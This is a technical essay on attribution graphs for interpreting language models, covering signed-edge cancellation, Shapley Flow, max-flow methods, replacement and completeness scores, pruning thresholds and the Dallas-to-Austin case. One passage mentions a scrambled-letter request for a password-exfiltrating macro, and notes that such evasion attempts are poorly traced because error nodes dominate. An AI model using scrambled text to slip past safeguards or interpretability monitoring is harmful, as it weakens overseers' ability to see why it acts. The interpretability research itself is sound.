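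Wright's coefficients keep their signs, and nothing requires the arrows into a variable to sum to 1. The same calculation works on the changed graph with effects per unit of activation. The direct path from f to y has a coefficient of 0.5. The path through g has −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the total is 0. An attribution graph takes over the multiplication but adds the requirement that each node's inputs form shares of a whole. Minus signs become a problem only at that point. (There is also a difference in subject matter, since Wright's numbers describe variation across a population and the graph's edges describe one prompt.)

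Causal mediation analysis asks Wright's question without assuming that effects are linear. A researcher changes an exposure from $x'$ to $x$ and wants to know how much of the change in an outcome $Y$ passes through a mediator $M$. Write $M(x)$ for the value the mediator takes when the exposure is $x$, and $Y(x,m)$ for the outcome when the exposure is $x$ and the mediator is $m$. Judea Pearl's definitions of 2001 are:

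$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(x, M(x'))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x', M(x'))]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(x', M(x))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x', M(x'))]$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of changing the exposure while holding the mediator at the value it would have had without the change. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of keeping the exposure fixed while moving the mediator to the value it would have taken if the exposure had changed. In a linear system the two add up to the total effect, and the proportion mediated is the NIE divided by the total effect.

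We can apply this with f as the exposure, going from 0 to 4, and g as the mediator. The network has no randomness, so we don't need to take averages.

| | Original graph | Changed graph |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with f at zero | 4 | 8 |
| Natural direct effect | 2 | 2 |
| Natural indirect effect, through g | 2 | −2 |
| Total effect | 4 | 0 |
| Proportion mediated | 50% | undefined |

The flow share is a proportion mediated when all edges are positive and no threshold affects the result. The exposure is the whole prompt, and the mediator is the chosen feature. In the original graph, removing both tokens lowers the logit from 8 to 2, a total effect of 6. Restoring only f to its old value raises the logit to 5, so the indirect effect is 3. The proportion mediated is 3/6, or 50%, which matches the flow share found earlier.

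In the changed graph, the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, which statisticians call inconsistent mediation. They usually advise reporting the two effects separately and using the proportion only when the signs agree. When the signs differ, a small change in one effect can flip the sign of the proportion. If the edge from f to g were −1.9, with 5.9 from x2 to keep g at 4, the total effect of f would be 0.1 and the proportion mediated −1,900%. With −2.1 and 6.1, the total effect would be −0.1 and the proportion 2,100%, though the mechanism is almost the same. In a study that estimates these effects from data, ordinary sampling error could produce either proportion.

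The same advice applies to attribution graphs. "Adds 2 directly and subtracts 2 through g" describes f more usefully than any of the percentages above, and is only slightly longer.

### Giving credit to edges

A single score for node f has to combine its +2 and −2. Methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, can avoid this by giving credit to edges. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) does this for causal graphs of a model's input variables. In its example, the season affects rain and sprinklers, these affect whether the pavement is wet, and a model predicts slipperiness from the sprinkler and the wetness. Methods that ignore the causal graph give the season no credit, since the model doesn't use it directly. Asymmetric Shapley values give the season all the credit and the wet pavement none. When edges get the credit,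 the effects of the season and the wet pavement can both appear.

Shapley Flow compares an input with a background input. Each edge passes its source's current value to its target, which uses the source's background value until then. A depth-first search follows the edges from the graph's sources in some order. Each time it reaches the output, it credits the resulting change in the output to every edge on the path just taken. The final credit is the average over all possible orders.

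The averaging matters for nonlinear functions. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both inputs change from 0 to 1. Removing either edge alone has no effect, so scoring edges by single removals would give both zero credit. Shapley Flow gives all the credit to the edge that transmits first, then averages over the two orders, so each edge gets half.

Wang and colleagues prove that only one way of assigning credit to edges satisfies their axioms. In any cut that separates the sources from the output, the edges' credits must sum to the total change in the output, and an edge that lies on two such cuts must get the same credit in both. An edge that never changes the output must get no credit. The credits for a weighted combination of models must be the same weighted combination of the models' separate credits. These axioms imply that the credit into each intermediate node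 equals the credit out of it.

On the changed graph, with zero as the background, the order makes no difference because everything is linear. The edge from f to y gets +2 and the edge from f to g gets −2, so both of f's effects are visible. The edge from x2 to g gets 6, the edge from g to y gets 4, and the direct edges from x2 and E to y get 1 each. Conservation then forces the credit into f to be zero, so crediting edges only moves the zero one step closer to the prompt. The edge from x1 to f has a raw weight of 3 but gets no credit, because x1's contributions through f cancel further on.

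*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) derives a similar rule from four axioms: flow into a node equals flow out, a redundant edge gets zero, equivalent edges get equal flow, and the flow responds linearly to linear changes. The recursive Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. The method first assigns the whole effect to a dummy node placed before the sources and divides it among that node's outgoing edges. At each later node, it calculates how much credit the node would have received if one of its outgoing edges had not passed on the change.

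Their own example has $X_3 = 5X_1$, $X_4 = X_5 = X_2$ and $Y = X_1 + X_3 + 2X_4 + 2X_5$. When both sources go from 0 to 1, $Y$ rises by 10. The dummy node sends 6 to $X_1$ and 4 to $X_2$. Of the 6, 1 goes directly to $Y$ and 5 go through $X_3$, and the 4 is split equally between $X_4$ and $X_5$. For f in the changed graph, the recursion starts from a credit of 0. If the edge to g had not passed on the change, f would have received 2, so that edge gets −2 and the direct edge gets +2, as in Shapley Flow.

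Neither rule is a practical replacement for influence scores on a large graph. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders for each explanation on data with 18 measurements per person, and Singal and colleagues say that making the calculation tractable beyond linear models is unfinished work. As long as no feature crosses its threshold, simple path products give the same credits. The axioms help most when a feature switches on or off, but the calculation then needs many orders through a graph that may have thousands of nodes.

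### A limit on what each path can carry

Multiplying fractions dilutes influence at every step. Maximum-flow attribution instead gives each edge a capacity and finds the largest total flow from the sources to the output. Every intermediate node must pass on exactly what it receives, so the edge with the smallest capacity limits the flow along a path. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) build on a 2020 method that used attention weights as capacities. They favor this approach because it considers all routes together, whereas many other methods score each input separately and miss interactions between inputs.

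In the original small graph, with edge weights as capacities, the maximum flow is 8 and fills every edge. Feature f carries 4 of the 8 units, or 50%, the same as its influence score. In the changed graph, with absolute values as capacities, the maximum flow is still 8, but f's share of it can vary. The edge from f to y must carry 2 units. The edge from g to y must carry 4, of which f can supply from 0 to 2 and x2 supplies the rest. So f can carry from 2 to 4 units, or 25% to 50% of the flow.

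Azarkhalili and Libbrecht find that such ties are frequent in practice, and they show that the ties undermine an earlier claim that these flows are Shapley values. Their remedy is a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow $f_e$ on an edge approaches its lower bound $l_e$ or its capacity $u_e$:

$$-\mu\sum_e \big[\log(f_e - l_e) + \log(u_e - f_e)\big]$$

When $\mu$ is positive, there is exactly one best flow. In the changed graph, the value it gives f lies somewhere inside the range. That value depends on the penalty, and nothing in the model's computation makes it a better choice than nearby values.

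Capacities can't be negative, so this method has to remove negative values first. In two of their three variants, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use gradients and set negative values to zero. Doing the same to the changed graph leaves f with 2 of 8 units, or 25%. The choice of capacities can change results on real data considerably. In a test on film reviews, they hid the highest-scoring words from a classifier and measured how far the probability of its original label fell. The average fall was 0.313 with attention weights alone and 0.498 with attention multiplied by its gradient, although both variants solve a maximum-flow problem. The test covers only input words, so it gives no direct evidence about intermediate nodes.

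### Closeness to the sum

A year before cross-layer transcoder graphs, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, traced predictions backwards through a transformer without training an additional network. The nodes of their graph are residual-stream vectors, and each is a sum of incoming vectors, $y = z_1 + \cdots + z_m$. The importance of an incoming vector depends on how close it lies to the sum:

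$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method divides each proximity by the total for all incoming vectors and keeps only the edges whose fraction exceeds a threshold. It was designed for speed. Ferrando and Voita report 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an established method that intervenes on the edges.

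The rule is easy to work out for single numbers. In the changed graph, g is 4 and its inputs are 6 and −2. The 6 has a proximity of 4 − 2 = 2. The −2 has a proximity of 0, because 4 − 6 is negative. All of g's credit therefore goes to x2, and multiplying along paths gives f a score of 0.25, the same as with clamping. If the inputs to g were 8 and −4, both proximities would be zero and the fractions would be undefined. This exact failure is unlikely with long vectors, but the example shows that keeping scores non-negative doesn't by itself protect a method from cancellation.

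A vector close to the sum may also have little effect on the answer, because it can make up most of a node's content without favouring one candidate token over another. Ferrando and Voita found attention heads that were almost always in their routes for the "Alice and Bob" type of sentence, but not in the circuit that earlier researchers found by intervention. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for similar sentences with three different names, so the heads contributed to the prediction in general but were not specific to the task.

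Such a subtraction needs a baseline, as do Shapley Flow and mediation analysis, and the choice of baseline can change the result. For example, GPT-2 has to complete prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. When these prompts were compared with versions that start in 1701, the heads responsible for the task did not look specific to it, because choosing a year after 1701 still requires comparing numbers. The same heads stood out when the starting year ended in "00" instead.

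### Cancellation in practice

Signed numbers can also cancel before anyone calculates a share. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) examines this in methods that look for the edges a model needs for a task. These methods score an edge by its indirect effect, the change in a measure such as a logit difference when the edge takes the value it has on another prompt. Computing this for every edge is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates it from gradients. Researchers then commonly add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so positive scores at some positions can cancel negative scores at others.

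In an illustration by Haklay and colleagues, an edge scores 100 at one position, more than any other edge, but its scores elsewhere have the opposite sign, so it ranks last when the scores are summed. The diagram is schematic, so they also measured the effect in GPT-2 small, ranking the edges once by summing signed scores over positions and once by summing absolute values. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two lists, compared with 3.9% between lists made by the same method from different samples of the data. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

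Summing absolute values across positions prevents cancellation, but it can rank an edge with a small effect at many positions above an edge with a large effect at one. When Haklay and colleagues compared these sums with the largest absolute value at any position, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges differed, against 3.6% for the control. They therefore treat each position separately. On the task with years, the resulting circuits were about as faithful to the full model as circuits that ignore position, and had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

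An attribution graph also keeps positions separate, but opposing routes can still cancel within a single edge. If f acted on g through one head with +5 and through another with −7, the edge would be −2, and taking its absolute value afterwards would give 2 instead of the combined magnitude of 12. Combining signed edges into one edge between supernodes, or averaging them over many prompts, can hide opposing effects in the same way.

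Chen and colleagues object to unsigned scores for the opposite reason. They point out that Information Flow Routes does not distinguish suppression from promotion. The sentences about Alice and Bob are a good test because the model has to suppress a name it has just seen. Earlier work found that GPT-2 small detects that the second "Bob" is a repetition and uses this to lower the score of "Bob" as an answer.

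In 100 such sentences, Chen and colleagues traced credit for the wrong answer, "Bob", back to each mention of the name. The first mention got 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the final name got 23.9% when they traced credit for that name and 8.7% when they traced it for another. So the second "Bob" supported the answer "Bob" about as little as an unrelated name would. In three of five larger models from the Pythia family, the second mention's credit was clearly negative, down to −39.6% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Taking the absolute value would make this look like strong support for "Bob", when the second mention actually suppresses that answer.

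The objection applies equally to influence scores made with absolute values, although Chen and colleagues criticise transcoder graphs only for the training they require. Their own method still adds up absolute credit over paths to rank which components feed into a given attention head, and they acknowledge that MLPs and early heads then score high simply because of the number of paths. The known connections return to the top when the ranking includes only paths through the right input to the head (query, key or value), but a researcher has to know in advance which input that is.

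## Two scores for a real graph: how much runs through features, and how much survives pruning

Anthropic's 18-layer research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via", a stock phrase from US patent correspondence, with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues built two attribution graphs for this completion, one with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and one with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each with 10 million features. In both graphs, some of the influence on "telephone" starts at error nodes and can't be traced back to the prompt. Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for.

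### Replacement and completeness

The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the logit that traces back to tokens. In terms of the random walk from the answer back towards the prompt, it is the probability that the walk ends at a token and not at an error node:

$$R = \frac{\sum_e B(y,e)}{\sum_e B(y,e) + \sum_\varepsilon B(y,\varepsilon)}$$

Here $e$ runs over the tokens and $\varepsilon$ over the error nodes. In the small graph worked by hand, where all edges are positive, $R$ is 0.75.

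The completeness score is an average over nodes. For each node $t$ that has inputs, take the fraction of its input that doesn't come from error nodes, and weight it by the node's influence score $I(t)$, with a weight of 1 for the logit:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I(t)\,\big(1-\sum_\varepsilon A(t,\varepsilon)\big)}{\sum_t I(t)}$$

| Node | Fraction of input not from E | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
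| f | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| g | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Sum | | 2 | 1.75 |

The completeness of the small graph is therefore 1.75/2 = 0.875. It is higher than the replacement score because, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, completeness gives partial credit. If a walk takes three steps through features and then ends at an error node on the fourth, it adds nothing to the replacement score, but three of its four steps still count towards completeness.

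The completeness score depends on which nodes are included in the average. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so a program that loops over every node may find no error among their inputs and give them a score of 1. The small graph would then score 2.75/3 = 0.917, partly because E would count as fully explained. Completeness scores from two programs are comparable only if both treat these nodes the same way.

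Short definitions of the replacement score can also mislead. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of paths from tokens to logits "that proceed entirely through feature nodes". Read literally, this fraction would be 1 for every graph, because error nodes have no inputs, so no path from a token can pass through one. The denominator has to include the paths that start at error nodes.

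A path can also count toward the replacement score without passing through a feature. The direct edge from x2 to y contributes 0.125 of the small graph's 0.75. A graph with no features could get a perfect score if it had only direct token-to-logit edges.

On the Neuronpedia website, the same two names refer to narrower scores. Users there assemble a subgraph by hand, and according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the scores credit only the features the user has grouped. If a user of the small graph kept g and left f out, and f then counted as an error, the replacement score would drop from 0.75 to 0.375, even though the transcoder would be just as good as before. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately publish no scores for their own simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out uninteresting but necessary features, such as those for "this is a math problem"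 in a graph about addition.

### The scores of the "telephone" graph

| Graph for "telephone" | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the CLT, 61% of the influence on "telephone" traces back to the prompt, compared with only 37% with PLTs, although the two graphs are almost equally complete.

These numbers are for one prompt, from a list that Ameisen and colleagues wrote to exercise basic abilities while they developed the method. For a wider evaluation, they used 260 short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding its books. They stopped at 260 because computing each graph takes a lot of computation. To avoid trivial cases, they randomly chose target tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In one patent passage, for example, the target is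 "coupled", which follows "optically" in a description of an optical fiber.

Switching from PLTs to a CLT raised the two scores the most, on average, across the unpruned graphs for these passages. Adding features also raised them a lot, with diminishing returns. The wider evaluation therefore supports the direction of the difference in the "telephone" graph, but not its exact size.

Larger models may well score lower. The best CLT for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the best one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had 21.7%. But reconstruction error doesn't fully determine the scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* evaluates features that cover a whole turn of a conversation, using unpruned graphs from 300 conversations. A nested set of features scored higher than per-token features aggregated over each turn afterwards, despite a slightly larger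 per-token error (0.167 against 0.162).

Ameisen and colleagues use the two scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts that the method handles badly, not as quantities to optimise. Even when a score is high, researchers still need interventions to test whether the features reproduce the model's own mechanism.

### Why longer paths lose more

Two graphs can have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores because completeness measures the loss per step, while the replacement score measures the loss over a whole path. If a fixed fraction of influence is lost to error nodes at every step, a longer path loses more of it.

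Suppose every step keeps the fraction $C$. A path of $n$ steps then keeps $C^n$. The mean path lengths of 2.3 for a CLT graph and 3.7 for a PLT graph come from a different prompt, the analogy about Croatia and Copenhagen, but they give a rough idea:

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

The published replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. This is only a rough check, because it takes its path lengths from another prompt and treats all steps as alike. Ameisen and colleagues don't make this check. In the small graph, where the token paths have a mean length of 2.08, the same shortcut gives 0.875^2.08 = 0.76, and the true value is 0.75.

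There is also an exact relation, which needs no borrowed lengths. Every walk that fails to reach a token leaks at exactly one step. The probability of leaking somewhere is therefore the average number of steps, $L$, multiplied by the average leak per step:

$$1 - R = L\,(1 - C)$$

For the small graph this gives 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. For the "telephone" graphs, solving for $L$ gives 0.39/0.20 ≈ 2.0 steps with the CLT and 0.63/0.22 ≈ 2.9 steps with PLTs. Most of the difference in replacement comes from length, since the walks are nearly 50% longer with PLTs while the leak per step is only 10% larger.

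The relation assumes that completeness averages only over nodes with inputs. If Ameisen and colleagues had included tokens and error nodes, the formula would contain $L+1$ instead of $L$, and the CLT walks would average about one step and hardly ever visit a feature. That is implausible for a graph of this kind, so the average probably excludes those nodes.

A CLT shortens paths partly by skipping steps that the model may take, which makes it less faithful to the model, as a later section covers. Its higher replacement score therefore doesn't come purely from greater accuracy. If two transcoders lose the same fraction of influence to error nodes at each step, one that merges five steps into one loses less in total than one that keeps them separate, whether or not the model performs those five steps.

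### A prompt that error nodes hide

The method also fails almost completely on some prompts, which is not visible in the averages. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request, written with scrambled letters and mixed capitals ("TAhT SEaRChEs fOS"), for an office macro that searches for and exfiltrates passwords. The model refuses, and the graph contains features related to refusal at the point where the reply begins. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

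The transcoder learned its features from ordinary text, so few of them fit a scrambled request. Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised that it reconstructs the model's activity poorly on such a prompt. They also note that their dictionaries are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model may represent. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a LessWrong post, argues more generally that error nodes carry a non-trivial share of causal influence, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts.

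This matters especially for safety research because attempts to get around a model's safeguards are often deliberately unusual. A flow share calculated on such a graph would describe only the few walks that reach a token.

### Pruning nodes, then edges

Even when features explain most of a computation, the full graph is too large to read because the 18-layer model has on the order of a hundred active features at each token position. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps.

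They begin with the nodes. They compute every node's influence score, sort the nodes from highest to lowest, and add up the scores from the top. They keep nodes until the running total reaches a threshold, by default 80% of the sum of all scores. In the small graph, where the sum is 2, the ranking is:

| Node | Influence score | Running total | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
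| g | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| x1 | 0.375 | 1.375 | 69% |
| x2 | 0.375 | 1.75 | 88% |
| E | 0.25 | 2 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps only nodes whose running share is at or below the threshold. At 80%, it keeps f, g and x1, and drops x2 and E. The choice of x1 over x2 is arbitrary because the two tokens are tied. A program that keeps the smallest set reaching 80% would also keep x2. In a graph with thousands of nodes, one node at the border rarely matters. A program also needs a special rule for the logit, whose score is zero in this step because nothing leads from it to itself.

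The second step prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. Each edge's score is its fraction of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence score, with the logit's score set to its probability. The score is the probability that a walk takes that edge. In the unpruned small graph, the edge from g to y scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the edge from x1 to f scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The program again sorts the scores and keeps the highest until they add up to at least 98% of the total, by default. All eight edges of the small graph would survive, because even the weakest accounts for more than 6% of the total.

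Real graphs shrink far more. With the default settings, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on prompt length. Much of the reduction in edges comes from the first step, removing nodes. Removing nine nodes out of ten leaves about one pair of nodes in a hundred, so if edges were spread evenly, the edge threshold would account for only a further factor of about five.

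After pruning, the surviving inputs of each node no longer sum to 1. The pseudocode rescales them before it ranks the edges, which doesn't harm the ranking but would distort a score. With only f, g and x1 left in the small graph, every rescaled walk ends at x1, so the replacement score would be 1. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting pruned nodes as errors when they score pruned graphs. The pruned small graph then has a replacement score of 0.375, half its value before pruning.

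### Why 80% of the influence is not 80% of the flow

After pruning, the small graph keeps 69% of the summed influence scores but only half of the flow from the tokens to the answer. The figures differ because the sum counts a path once for each node on it. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their thresholds correspond only "very roughly speaking" to the percentage of influence that pruning preserves.

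Long paths therefore get extra weight. Suppose 60% of walks from an answer pass through a chain of four features, and the rest are split evenly among twenty other features, with each walk passing through just one. Leaving tokens aside, the chain's scores add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and the other features' scores add up to 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. The chain has 86% of the total score but carries 60% of the flow. Pruning to the smallest set of features that reaches 80% of the total score keeps only the chain. The pruned graph would seem to show a single mechanism, though 40% of the influence took other routes.

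A path also breaks if pruning removes any node on it. A dropped node with a score of 0.05 cuts at most 5% of all walks, so the total loss can't exceed the summed scores of the dropped nodes. Because all the scores together add up to the mean walk length $L$, a threshold $\theta$ that the kept nodes reach gives

$$\text{walks lost to pruning} \le (1-\theta)\,L$$

At a threshold of 0.8, this limit is 40% of walks if they average two steps and 60% if they average three. The "telephone" scores imply an average of roughly two steps for the CLT and three for the PLTs, so the same threshold may cut much more from a PLT graph. The actual loss is usually smaller than the limit, because one walk can pass through several dropped nodes and some of the lost walks would have ended at an error node anyway.

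Completeness is a poor measure of this loss because it has the same denominator as the pruning threshold. If we still average over every node that had inputs before pruning, using the original weights, completeness after pruning equals the surviving non-error nodes' share of the summed scores. For the pruned small graph, this is 1.375/2 = 0.69. A threshold on summed scores therefore nearly determines completeness, while the replacement score can fall much further.

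### How far to prune

For another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", Ameisen and colleagues published graphs at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Going from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 4 points. Going on to 0.8 removes 82 more nodes and lowers completeness by 13 points, and going to 0.7 removes only 28 more but lowers it by another 12 points. 0.9 looks like a good compromise for anyone who can read a graph of 137 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call their defaults arbitrary, having chosen them by hand to balance important paths against readability.

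Later work has largely kept these thresholds. The library by Hanna and colleagues has the same defaults, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) keeps features that account for 80% of the effect on the logit and edges that account for 95%. It prunes at 50% for one illustration, which compares the circuits for a sentence about the seasons in three languages. *Probe Prompting* has a higher default of 95%, which typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. A program then groups the remaining features, so readability matters less at that stage.

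Graphs pruned at the same threshold can still differ in size. *DifFRACT* applies the 80% node threshold to an image-generating model that processes image and text in separate streams. Graphs for text features started smaller than graphs for image features but were larger after pruning. A few nodes held most of the influence on the image features, so few were needed to reach 80%, whereas the influence on text features was spread over many nodes.

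The concentration of influence may itself be informative. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces graphs back from a linear probe instead of a logit. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, in a model's activity. The paper measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For toxicity, influence was more concentrated in layers where the probe was accurate. The pattern was weaker for truthfulness. A fixed threshold would therefore tend to give small graphs for toxicity in the layers that represent it well, and a reader who compared only the number of nodes left might wrongly conclude that the computation was simpler overall.

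### Building only part of the graph

For long prompts, computing the full graph and then discarding nine nodes in ten wastes compute. Finding a node's incoming edges takes one backward pass through the model, so the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of active features. To trace only the most influential nodes, Ameisen and colleagues start with the logits, estimate which of the newly found features have the most influence, trace those, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. They treat untraced features as errors throughout.

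In the small graph, tracing only y reveals its direct edges. The only explained path is from x2, so the replacement score starts at 0.125. Feature g has the highest provisional score, 0.5. Tracing it reveals a second path from x2, which raises the replacement score to 0.375. Tracing f then adds the paths from x1 and raises the score to its final value of 0.75.

If a graph is cut off before it includes all the active features, its replacement score will be too low, regardless of the transcoder's quality. Hanna and colleagues' library caps the number of feature nodes at 7,500 by default. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt would reach this cap after about 75 tokens, though the number varies between transcoders. Comparing the replacement scores of short and long prompts is therefore risky unless the cap is high enough for both.

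The greedy order can also miss influential features. A feature's provisional score counts only the paths found so far, so a feature that affects the answer through many weak intermediate features may stay near the bottom of the queue. Raising the cap would help, but it requires more backward passes.

### How small a subgraph can reproduce the output

Pruning scores add up the influence that remains in the graph after pruning, and calculating them doesn't require running the model on the pruned graph. A stricter test keeps a small part of the computation, removes the rest and checks whether the model still produces the same output.

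*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its graph builds on Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, so it has no transcoder features. The edges are the vectors that attention heads, MLPs and the residual connection contribute to the residual stream. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and an input of 100 tokens, the graph has about 6,300 nodes and 5 million edges.

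They choose a subgraph by scoring each edge by the size of its vector as a fraction of the sizes of all vectors entering the same node. Ferrando and Voita instead measured how close each vector was to the sum of those vectors, but Kervadec and colleagues found that plain size worked at least as well as such similarity measures. A search starts from the last token in the last layer and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge available until it reaches an edge limit. They then run the model with all other edges set to zero and compare its output probabilities with the original ones. For each model, they did this at 26 edge limits on up to 5,000 sentences or sentence pairs from Wikipedia.

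About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the subgraph recovered 40% to 60% of the probability mass, and further gains required about ten times as many edges. The first 0.1% were mostly in early layers and varied little between inputs, while the edges added after that came increasingly from attention heads in later layers.

*Circuit Tracing*'s default pruning keeps about 0.2% of edges, which is close to the size of this core. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the graphs have different units. One edge in Kervadec and colleagues' graph can carry the whole output of an MLP, which a transcoder would split into many features. Their core for a 100-token input still has about 5,000 edges, far more than a person can read. Their study supports the assumption behind pruning, that a small part of the computation can produce the top answer, but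 it doesn't show that the nodes kept by an 80% threshold can do so.

It does suggest that the necessary size depends on what a researcher wants to explain. A graph large enough to explain the top token may be far too small to explain the model's probabilities for the alternatives. *A Mechanistic Estimation of Computation Density in Transformer-based LLMs* (2026) instead fixes the acceptable error in the output and counts how many edges a model needs to stay within it. This count, which the paper calls the trace size, gives each prompt its own budget. Kervadec and colleagues found that computation was denser when the model was less certain of its output and when the next word was rare. A fixed budget of nodes or edges is therefore likely to explain least on the prompts where the answer is hardest for the model to predict.

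## The Dallas, Texas, Austin graph: the share through an intermediate concept

The replacement score covers all of a graph's features, but researchers usually want to know about one concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have taken two steps, as a person probably would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. If it did take both steps, researchers can ask how much of the influence on "Austin" passes through Texas.

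### Two routes to "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues built the attribution graph with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 30 million features and grouped related features by hand into supernodes. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" feed a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". "Dallas" also feeds "say Austin" without going through "Texas", so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a direct association at the same time.

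To check this in the model itself, the researchers inhibited each supernode in turn by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's completions were no longer capitals.

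Lindsey and colleagues then changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and got a matching graph, with "California" features in place of the "Texas" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, though features for places that aren't U.S. states needed stronger injections to change the answer.

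The replacement is better evidence than the suppression, because almost any disturbance can suppress an answer. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran thousands of such swaps on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in four domains of factual recall. In three of the four, random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the sets chosen by concept. But the random sets didn't steer the model towards any particular new answer.

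Neither experiment gives a percentage, so a share would have to come from the graph. If effects were linear, setting a feature to the negative of its usual activity would remove twice its contribution, so the drop in "Austin" would overstate the feature's share. In the swap, the researchers choose how strongly to inject "California". A strong enough injection could produce "Sacramento" even if most of the usual influence on "Austin" went through the shortcut. The swap does show that the model has a route through the state and that this route can control the answer.

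### The share of what, and through which features

The following graph imitates the Dallas case with invented numbers. Its two tokens are "Dallas" and "capital". The features t1 and t2 both respond to Texas, c responds to cities in Texas, s is a "say Austin" feature, and y is the logit of "Austin". Each row gives the fraction of a node's input that comes from each source node. The graph has no negative edges or error nodes.

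| Target | Dallas | capital | t1 | t2 | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Here t1 and t2 form the "Texas" supernode. A random walk back from y goes straight to t2 with probability 0.2. It goes to s with probability 0.5, and from there to t1 or t2 with probability 0.4, which adds another 0.2. So 40% of the influence passes through this supernode.

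This percentage is correct as a share of the whole prompt's influence, but 40% of that influence comes from the word "capital", and we wouldn't expect that part to pass through Texas. To compare the two-step route with the shortcut, we should count only the influence that starts at "Dallas", which is 0.6 of the total. The share through Texas is then 0.4/0.6, or 67%.

The feature c is harder to deal with. It could represent the fact that Dallas is in Texas, or it could just be a more general version of "Dallas". Including it raises both shares:

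| Features in the "Texas" group | Share of the prompt's influence | Share of the influence of "Dallas" |
|---|---|---|
| t2 | 35% | 58% |
| t1 and t2 | 40% | 67% |
| t1, t2 and c | 50% | 83% |

The edges are the same in these rows, but the share of the influence of "Dallas" that bypasses Texas is a sixth if c belongs to the group and a third if it doesn't.

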